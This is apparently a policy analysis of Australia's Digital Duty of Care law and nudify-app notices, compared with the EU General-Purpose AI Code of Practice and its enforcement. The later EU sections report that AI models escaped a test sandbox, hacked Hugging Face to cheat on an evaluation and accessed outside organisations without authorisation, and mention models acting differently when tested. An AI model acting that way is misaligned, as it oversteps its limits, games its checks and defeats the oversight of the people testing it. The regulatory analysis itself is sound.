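Australia's change began with a 2024 independent review of the Online Safety Act by Delia Rickard, a former consumer-protection official at the competition regulator. Its main conclusions appear in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), which summarises the government's case for the reform. The review found that the codes and standards, together with unenforceable government expectations for online services, had "delivered important protections" but were no longer enough for the scale and complexity of online harm.

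The review objected that the Act concentrated on harmful material, when much of the harm came from how services work, for example through algorithms that amplify material or AI that makes deepfakes. A company could meet every rule about classes of content and still profit from a design that hurt its users. Rickard therefore recommended a single duty of care, which would require a service to assess and reduce foreseeable risks from its own products. The review also noted that Britain and the EU had moved to systems of this kind, so international companies would face more similar rules across countries.

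The Office of Impact Analysis lists among the benefits of reform moving away from a "burdensome and complicated" system for making codes, without giving platforms safe harbours. That description of the system is hard to dispute, since each instrument took between 18 and 32 months. Whether to give platforms safe harbours is a real choice.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes certain listed steps. Britain's codes provide one, which gives companies certainty and a good reason to follow the code. But the safe harbour also protects a company that has taken every listed step when its product causes harm the list didn't anticipate, as image generators can.

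The government's proposal kept powers to make codes, which would help services comply with the duty, but following a code would not settle whether they had complied. Australian workplace safety law already works in a similar way. A court can treat an approved code as evidence of what an employer could reasonably have done, and the employer may show that it took other measures that were as good. This seems a sensible compromise for AI services too, although a small company would understandably prefer to know for certain when it has done enough.

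The timing of the review and the government's response matters for judging the codes. The review dates from 2024, when eSafety was still writing the 2024 Standard, which took effect that December. The first warning to a nudify company came in September 2025. The government released its response on 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). The age-restricted material code for apps and websites was then five weeks old, and eSafety had not yet issued either of its two directions under it.

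After that the government moved quickly. It released an exposure draft of the bill for comment on 8 September, before introducing it to Parliament, and the department's consultation closed on 22 September. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, 78 days after the draft appeared. The two-week comment period for a general law covering the whole internet was less than half the 30 days that the 2021 Act requires for a single industry code. The speed is a little misleading, because the duty will apply about three years after the review, which is no quicker than the 2024 Standard was.

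### The new power over nudify apps and websites

The September exposure draft added a short part on fake nude material to the Online Safety Act. Under its section 86B, eSafety can act if it has reasonable grounds to be satisfied of either of two things about an app or website:

- someone designed it for the predominant purpose of generating fake nude material
- people are predominantly using it for that

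eSafety can then give a notice to an app store or a search engine. The notice can require the company to remove the app, to remove links to the app or website, and to remove advertising for it, information about it or access to it. The company has 24 hours, unless eSafety allows longer, and must comply as far as it is able. The maximum penalty is 6,000 penalty units, which for a company comes to A$10.92 million at the current value. The draft also points to the general rule on continuing contraventions, so a company that stays in breach could face that maximum again for each further day. Parliament had switched that rule off for the codes.

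The passed law seems to follow this design. Telecompaper describes it as covering apps and websites predominantly designed or used to generate fake nude images, which is the draft's test. Telecompaper also mentions "removal and blocking notices", but the draft had no separate blocking notice. Either Parliament added one late, perhaps addressed to internet providers, or the phrase loosely describes removing access. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill lists notices for fake nude material and for links but has no heading for blocking, which makes the second explanation a little more likely. The difference matters because a block by internet providers would also stop people who type in an address they know.

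Under section 86B as drafted, the operator of a nudify site commits no offence and receives no notice, so in this respect the power falls short of the ban the government announced in 2025. It may still achieve more than a ban against anonymous foreign operators, who have little to fear from a fine that Australia will almost certainly never collect. Apple, Google and Microsoft have offices, money and lawyers in Australia and will presumably obey a notice within the day. eSafety would no longer have to rely on a search engine's industry code or on a delisting power made for class 1 material.

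The power also fills the gap on images of adults, at least for dedicated tools. Section 86B applies regardless of how old the person in the picture is or whether the site checks the age of its users. If the three British services that reopened with age checks are still mainly producing fake nudes, eSafety could have them removed from search results even though their customers are all adults.

The word "predominantly" will exclude many tools, however. Many of the apps the Tech Transparency Project found are ordinary photo editors that can also undress someone. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images, but that is clearly not what people mainly use it for. An operator could also add harmless filters to obscure the purpose of its app, which is presumably why the draft contains a second test based on use. Use is harder to prove, because traffic figures record only visits, not what visitors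 made.

Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment with image-editing demos on Hugging Face illustrates the evidence eSafety would need. About 61% of the requests they logged were attempts to undress or sexualise the person pictured. If a real demo showed the same pattern, eSafety could plausibly argue that people were predominantly using it for fake nudes. However, some of those requests were for bikinis or poses, and one page on a large site may not count as a website of its own.

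Removing nudify sites from search can affect only some visits, because about three quarters of visits to the busiest sites don't come through search. The notices should do more to stop newcomers than regular users, though they would make it harder for regular users to find a replacement if a site they know closes. An operator with a stock of similar addresses can still switch to a new one each week. The draft does not include payment companies, web hosts or Telegram among the recipients of notices.

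Two smaller provisions in the draft would help outsiders judge the results. eSafety would have to report each year how many of these notices it has given, and the Administrative Review Tribunal could review a decision to give one. But the number of notices only measures enforcement, and the draft doesn't require eSafety to publish traffic before and after a notice.

Under the draft, if eSafety has issued a removal notice for an intimate image and the link still works, it can also order a search engine to drop the link within 24 hours. The old law allowed such orders only for class 1 material, so a woman had no equivalent remedy if a foreign site refused to remove a fake nude of her.

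### The general duty

Reuters reported that the rest of the law takes effect in a year, when it replaces the codes. Providers will have to detect and reduce risks from harmful content, write a risk assessment every year, and protect under-18s from pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Users will have to prove their age to see pornography, so the statute keeps the kind of rule that eSafety enforced against nudify services in 2026. The duty of care applies to AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*).

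The bill as introduced set a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, twice the current maximum for breaking a standard. The final version allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue. That exceeds A$109.2 million only for companies with annual revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the late change was aimed at the largest companies. Unless a fixed sum also applies, a nudify operator with revenue of A$10 million would face a fine of at most A$0.5 million, far less than the current maximum.

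For small foreign operators, the powers to investigate probably matter more. Under the draft, eSafety could require a provider to name a contact who lives in Australia, and serving documents on that person would count as serving them on the provider. It could summon people to answer questions on oath, with up to 12 months in prison for refusing. Its staff could also use false identities to open accounts and test services, and could generate material with AI if producing it is legal. This would let eSafety show in minutes that a site undresses a synthetic adult. It probably could not run the same test with pictures of children because of the limit to lawful material, which was one of the difficulties with enforcing the 2024 Standard.

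University researchers would get similar authority to open test accounts, though not to generate material. They could also request data from providers under data access schemes, and providers could charge no more than their reasonable costs. These powers would make an Australian study of how many people use nudify tools much easier. All of these provisions were in the part of the draft that starts after a year.

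The general duty lacks the detail of the 2024 Standard. Hugging Face's terms contain a clause on minimising the risk of abuse because section 13(3) of the Standard required hosts to include one. Once the Standard goes, hosts will have to work out from the general duty whether they still need that clause, whether they must remove a model after a complaint, and how much they must know about the models they carry. eSafety could answer these questions in a new code. If it doesn't, hosts' duties may become broader but easier to dispute.

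### Free expression and vague duties

The conservative Coalition was the most prominent opponent. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party accepted that children need protection but objected to "sweeping powers over lawful speech, news, political debate". It said the draft had inadequate safeguards for journalism and left too much to the communications minister.

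The reasoning behind this worry is sound, because a company that faces an enormous fine for leaving harmful material up and no penalty for removing lawful material will remove too much. In a summary published by the Office of Impact Analysis, the government acknowledges that services may become more risk-averse than intended, for example through stricter moderation, and it relies on guidance to prevent this. Model hosts have already done this under private pressure, when Civitai and Tensor.Art removed lawful pornography along with deepfakes to satisfy their payment companies.

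Vague wording makes this worse, because a company that can't tell what is prohibited will restrict more than it has to. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) raised a possible chilling effect on expression and the difficulty of telling users apart by age. The Senate committee's report has sections on the clarity of the duty, the definitions of harm, and excluded material such as public health information, works of public interest and religious material. So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) reports that Parliament amended the definitions concerning hostile attitudes to women and gender equality before passing the bill. The communications minister, Anika Wells, felt the need to say that the law was "not about disagreeing with feminism", which shows a drafting problem, at least in borderline cases.

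Other critics think that the duty does too little for free expression. In an analysis published two days after the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft defined a safe online environment so narrowly that companies would probably not have to consider risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess those risks. On this view, the duty should also cover the harm companies can do to free expression, and the Coalition's campaign made that improvement less likely.

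These objections have little force against the power over nudify tools taken alone, because an app whose main purpose is to make fake nudes of real people contributes hardly anything to public debate. However, the draft allows eSafety to order a search engine to remove "information about" such an app or website. Read literally, that could include a newspaper investigation that names the site, or research like the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's. eSafety would presumably not want to hide such work, but the risk is plausible because it has withheld the names of every nudify service it has acted against to avoid advertising them. An exception for news and research would have no drawback.

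The codes were also vague. They required "appropriate steps" and left providers to decide whether a risk was "immaterial". Vagueness in the new duty is more serious because the fines are larger and industry has lost a text that it had negotiated and therefore understood. However, Parliament debated and amended the duty, whereas it could never disallow an industry code. The minister has also said that the law will not cover low-risk small businesses, which partly addresses Nottingham's old complaint about personal websites and clubs.

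The law as passed aims to let victims sue over a platform's design and operation, which the codes never did. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, pointed out that the original framework had no dedicated right to compensation for people a service had already harmed. A woman might be able to sue if a large company's image generator made a fake nude image of her, but a student whose classmates used an anonymous site will find nobody to sue.

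### Whether the repeal shows that the codes failed

The codes and the 2024 Standard will end about a year after the law's assent, near the end of 2027. The draft repeals the division of the Act under which industry and eSafety made them. By then, the age-restricted material code that covers nudify services will have been in force for roughly 20 months, about as long as it took to make. The grace period on the older rules ended in June 2025, so companies will have faced active enforcement of those rules for about two and a half years.

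The review recommended the new duty before there was any such enforcement to assess, so the repeal should not be read as a judgement on it. Even if eSafety had won three court cases against nudify operators in 2025, the government would very probably still have introduced the bill, because the main arguments for it concern algorithms and addictive design. In November 2025 the Commissioner said the withdrawal of the British services showed that the codes and standards were working, which was a fair claim about those services.

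A stronger criticism is that in September 2026 the government listed the "widespread availability" of AI tools for deepfake intimate images among the reasons for reform, less than three months after eSafety announced that seven of the most used nudify services had withdrawn or were complying. Both statements can be true if there are many more than seven services. But ministers would hardly have needed a special power to remove such tools from app stores and search engines if the codes had made them hard to find in Australia.

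The case for that power rests on two failures that enforcement could not have fixed. The codes and standards did not protect adults from having their images made, and they gave eSafety only an indirect way to make gatekeepers act. The first failure came from the statute. Parliament had built the scheme around classes of material, so industry could not have corrected this by drafting better codes. The second was partly a matter of drafting, since a better app store code could have required stores to remove a nudify app when eSafety identified it.

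So the law is evidence against Australia's version of co-regulation more than against co-regulation itself. Industry drafting was slow and repeatedly left out AI harms, and the government was right to stop depending on it. Codes can still be used, because the September proposal included powers to make them under the new duty. If eSafety writes a code for image generators and model hosts, it could keep the useful parts of the 2024 Standard, extend them to images of adults and finish well before the duty begins. Waiting until the repeal to start would leave hosts without specific rules during the drafting.

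The old rules remain binding until the repeal, but companies know when they will end. A provider that has put off building a screen for photos of children now has less reason to build it to the Standard's specifications. eSafety also has less reason to begin a court case that could outlast the rules, although liability for earlier breaches normally survives under Australia's general rules on repealed laws. The Grok investigation is the obvious one to finish before the repeal.

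The opposition has promised to repeal the new law if it wins in 2028, only months after the duty begins, which adds to the uncertainty. Repealing the law would not by itself bring back the codes, so Australia could be left with neither. That prospect may matter more than the size of the fine to a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

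## Industry codes for more capable AI

Codes backed by a regulator now also cover the most powerful AI models. The most detailed is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It explains how companies that build general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, can meet their duties under the AI Act. It mainly addresses risks much larger than those of a nudify service, including major cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI model. The companies it covers are much easier to find than the operators of nudify services.

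### How the EU wrote its Code

*Article 56* of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, safety experts, civil society groups and representatives of member states, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). AI companies could comment on several drafts, but unlike Australia's industry associations, they did not write the text.

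The drafting took nine months, about two more than planned. The AI Office could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August 2026, some 22 months after the Commission appointed the experts. That is about as slow as Australia, which took 18 to 32 months, counted to the day the rules took effect.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

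### What the safety chapter requires

The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs first writes a framework that explains how it will measure risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each new model, it then goes through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every company has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others and write scenarios of how each could come about.
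2. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with measurable tiers that it has set in advance, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin.
4. **Reduce them if they are not.** It can filter training data, monitor use, limit access or hold the model back, and then it assesses the model again.
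5. **Report.** The AI Office receives a Model Report, with the test results and the reasons for going ahead, by the time the model goes on the market.
6. **Keep watching.** The company monitors the released model, reports serious incidents, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed.

The testing rules are fairly demanding. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Outside evaluators must also test it, unless it is no riskier than a model already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. At a minimum, the company must also protect the model from theft by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million.

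The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

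The company decides whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning but does not approve the release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter one in the meantime.

The Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples a company should draw on when it looks for further risks. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker image models can make fake nudes. A company can therefore probably leave such images out of its assessment. The EU's separate ban on nudification apps covers them instead. xAI signed the safety chapter, but Grok still produced its sexualised images, seven months before the AI Office could enforce the Act against model developers.

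### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls this a presumption of conformity. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (early 2025).

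The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models and never joined Thorn's principles, also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

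A company that does not sign the Code still has the same legal duties if its model is on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it must demonstrate compliance by other means. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* anticipated that some companies might deliberately not sign, expecting the regulator to first pursue signatories that broke their commitments. The Commission might be able to respond by giving the Code "general validity" across the EU, a power the Act grants without defining the term. On one reading, this would let the Commission make the Code binding on everyone, much as the German state can extend a wage agreement to a whole sector, but the Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

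| | EU Code | Australian industry code |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Industry associations |
| Whom it binds | Nobody directly, since the duties are in the Act | Every company in that section of the industry |
| If a company refuses | It must show that it meets the Act another way | eSafety can direct it to comply, then seek a penalty |
| If the draft is inadequate | The Commission may write common rules | eSafety may write a standard |
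| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | A$54.6 million for disobeying a direction |

The EU's arrangement is closer to Britain's codes than to Australia's, because a company can meet the same duty without following the code. This helps a firm that has a better method, but it gives the AI Office more work, since it has to judge each alternative separately.

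### The AI Office's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, goes through these powers article by article and adds that the AI Office can have a model taken off the market. Eight days later a further regulation took effect. It sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

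Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

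By then the office had a real case to deal with. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the Code. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

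OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc, 2026).

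This follows the enforcement pyramid, with cooperation first, then formal questions, then perhaps a case. It is too early to say whether the AI Office is moving quickly. Four months without a finding is not long compared with Australia, where eSafety had still published none on Grok after ten months.

The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act exempts research, so incidents during testing fall outside it. The Code covers a model's whole life, including its development before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring the part of the Code that applies before release, and that part would be voluntary, like Thorn's principles. This gap matters more than the size of the fines because some of the most dangerous moments come before release.

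### Few companies and repeated dealings

Codes seem to work best with a small number of identifiable companies, a condition that frontier AI meets far better than nudification does. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudify sites, many with unknown owners. OpenAI also could not close and reopen under another name to avoid a code.

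The drafters warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and they urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. The enforcement unit had 36 people in July 2026, which for ten companies is between three and four people each. The drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 AI Office staff worked on AI safety.

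The two sides also deal with each other regularly, through Model Reports, yearly reviews of each company's framework and a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs. This repeated contact makes tit-for-tat possible, because a regulator can punish a company one month and forgive it the next.

Competition could still make cheating worthwhile. In the invented tit-for-tat game, an expected later loss of 20 deterred a firm from cheating for a gain of 10. If skipping a safety test lets the firm release a model before its rivals and gain 30, the gain exceeds that loss. A company that expects the next two years to decide who wins the market will care even less about what the regulator does in year five.

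### What a regulator can see

Compliance is much harder to observe at an AI company than on a nudify site, where anyone can notice a missing age check. Nobody outside an AI company can see whether its staff tested a model properly or cut testing short to meet a release date.

The Code addresses this mainly by requiring documents. The company must write a Model Report containing all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

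Even an honest company may not know how risky its model is. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with the risks in the Code and found gaps in what they cover. Passing the available tests proves little about a risk that none of them measures. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The Commission's November questions covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

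One approach is for outside assessors to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

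An assessor who works inside a company can notice things that never reach a report, such as a team quietly dropping a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar, with rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. The assessors are there by invitation, though. The companies agree to the scope, and a company with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone. The Code requires outsiders to test models, but it asks for outside checks on the company's own procedures only "as appropriate". A natural next version of that rule would require resident assessors.

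### Whether the top sanction is credible

The Commission can collect fines from AI companies more easily than from anonymous nudify sites, because AI companies have money, staff and customers in Europe. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The fines may still be too small for this industry. A hypothetical company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If waiting three months to finish its safety tests would cost €1 billion in lost business, releasing the model early would be cheaper even if the fine were certain. Three months off the EU market would cost the company €1.25 billion in sales, so the threat of removal, unlike the fine, would make waiting cheaper. This suggests that the power to remove a model matters more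 than the fine.

The Commission would also find this power the hardest to use. Many European businesses would lose a tool they depend on, and most of the companies concerned are American at a time when the EU is trying to win American support for global AI rules. Baldwin and Black warned about sanctions so drastic that nobody believes the regulator will use them. Restricting one dangerous feature or one new version would be a more believable threat, and the Commission should probably prepare that option first.

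### Harms that a regulator cannot correct

Escalation depends on the regulator being able to correct the problem after the first breach. That is roughly true of nudify services, although the correction comes too late for the first victims. Suppose a site would harm 100 people a month for two years, but a warning makes it stop after three months. The site harms 300 people, and the warning spares the other 2,100, or 87.5% of the total. If all the harm comes from a single event, such as an attack with a pathogen that a model helped to design, a warning after the event prevents none of it.

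The regulator can also learn from frequent harms whether its rules work, but not from rare ones. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, there is an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a good code cuts the yearly risk to 1%, that chance rises only to 90%, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the code had worked.

The Code lists irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic, and it refers to the precautionary principle. Its duty to hold a model back until the risks are acceptable applies before harm occurs, unlike a direction to comply. But some of the details still rely on correcting problems later. A company can skip parts of an assessment by showing that its model is no riskier than an earlier one. If the earlier model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another comparison or do the full assessment.

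The EU can still use escalation if the AI Office applies it to the failures that come before a disaster. Late Model Reports, missing outside evaluations and insecure test environments are frequent, visible and correctable. So are near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Office can warn a company many times about a weak test environment, and punish it if it does nothing, before any model causes a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was more than a near miss, because a company suffered a breach, but it was small enough to learn from. This approach works only for failures that give some warning, not for hazards that first appear at full scale.

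For the most serious risks, the regulator would need to act before release, for example by requiring companies to get its approval once a model reaches a certain tier. This licensing requirement would go beyond the Code. It would also make the AI Office responsible for delays and mistakes, and its fairly small staff would have to judge evidence that the companies understand better.

### Models that anyone can download

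The Commission can order a developer to take a model off the EU market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The image models behind many nudify tools raised the same problem. An open model with dangerous abilities would be much more serious, because a single copy could do great harm and anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards with a little further training.

The Code partly anticipates this. It requires safeguards to withstand such training, taking into account how the company releases the model, and one of its suggested measures is not to publish the parameters at first. But it exempts a model from the entire security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one downloadable model.

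The exemption makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But it means that one company's decision to publish a strong model relaxes the duties of every signatory with a weaker one. Meta or a Chinese developer could trigger this without having signed the code. The text also gives no method for comparing a downloadable model with one that is worse at most things but better at biology. A narrower exemption that applied only when the downloadable model was at least as dangerous on each of the four main risks would avoid the worst outcome.

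### Speed, expertise and capture

Supporters say codes adapt faster than statutes and draw on knowledge that only the companies have. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues for a "living framework" that regulators update regularly, and suggests that this could keep up better than formal technical standards, which may one day replace the Code. The Code's safety chapter makes companies share information that a legislature could not have written into a law. They have to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, and describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months.

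The EU's drafters also showed more foresight than Australia's industry associations, whose early drafts left out AI products that were already on sale. The EU text of July 2025 listed loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess, and sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model) as a defence against a model copying itself elsewhere. A year later, models escaped from a sandbox. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the EU's experts were asked to think about AI and the Australian associations mostly were not, but it gives some support to having independent experts write the codes.

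Foreseeing the escapes did not prevent them, though, and they happened at companies that had signed the Code. The AI Office could not yet enforce anything in July 2026, so the incidents are better evidence of how promises work without a regulator than of how the Code works now.

Critics reply that codes still lag behind the technology. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. By the time enforcement began thirteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had models that could break into other companies' systems. The drafters suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, which is too slow at this pace. Broad wording helps a little, because a duty to use "state of the art" methods tightens as the methods improve. The European Commission can also explain the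 text without rewriting it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, is a guide to the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

Capture by the industry is a subtler danger. The Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of the most advanced models accept as best, so if they all settle for a weak test, that test becomes best practice. The drafters limited this risk by requiring model evaluations to meet the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Whoever judges what counts as the state of the art will then decide how strict the Code is. That judgment could easily end up being made in the taskforce of signatories, where companies and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code.

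Ayres and Braithwaite would have wanted public-interest groups included. The EU has an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel, both of which can advise the AI Office. In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for non-commercial views and one for commercial views. The Panel, made up mostly of academics, held a special meeting in October on loss of control. Outsiders in Australia have no comparable role. It is not yet clear whether either EU body influences how the taskforce interprets the Code.

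The last objection is that a company that can satisfy the law by following a code has little reason to do more. A related problem, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, is that companies will stop offering extra safeguards if the regulator enforces them as strictly as the legal minimum. The paper suggests clearly separating the two.

For now, the more pressing worry is probably that companies will drop safety practices they already have. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft in detail with what leading companies already did or had promised voluntarily. A rule that copies existing practice adds little at first, and critics of Australia's codes could make the same point. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety promises. Writing a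 practice into a code makes it harder for a company to drop it when a competitor does, provided that the AI Office notices if it does.
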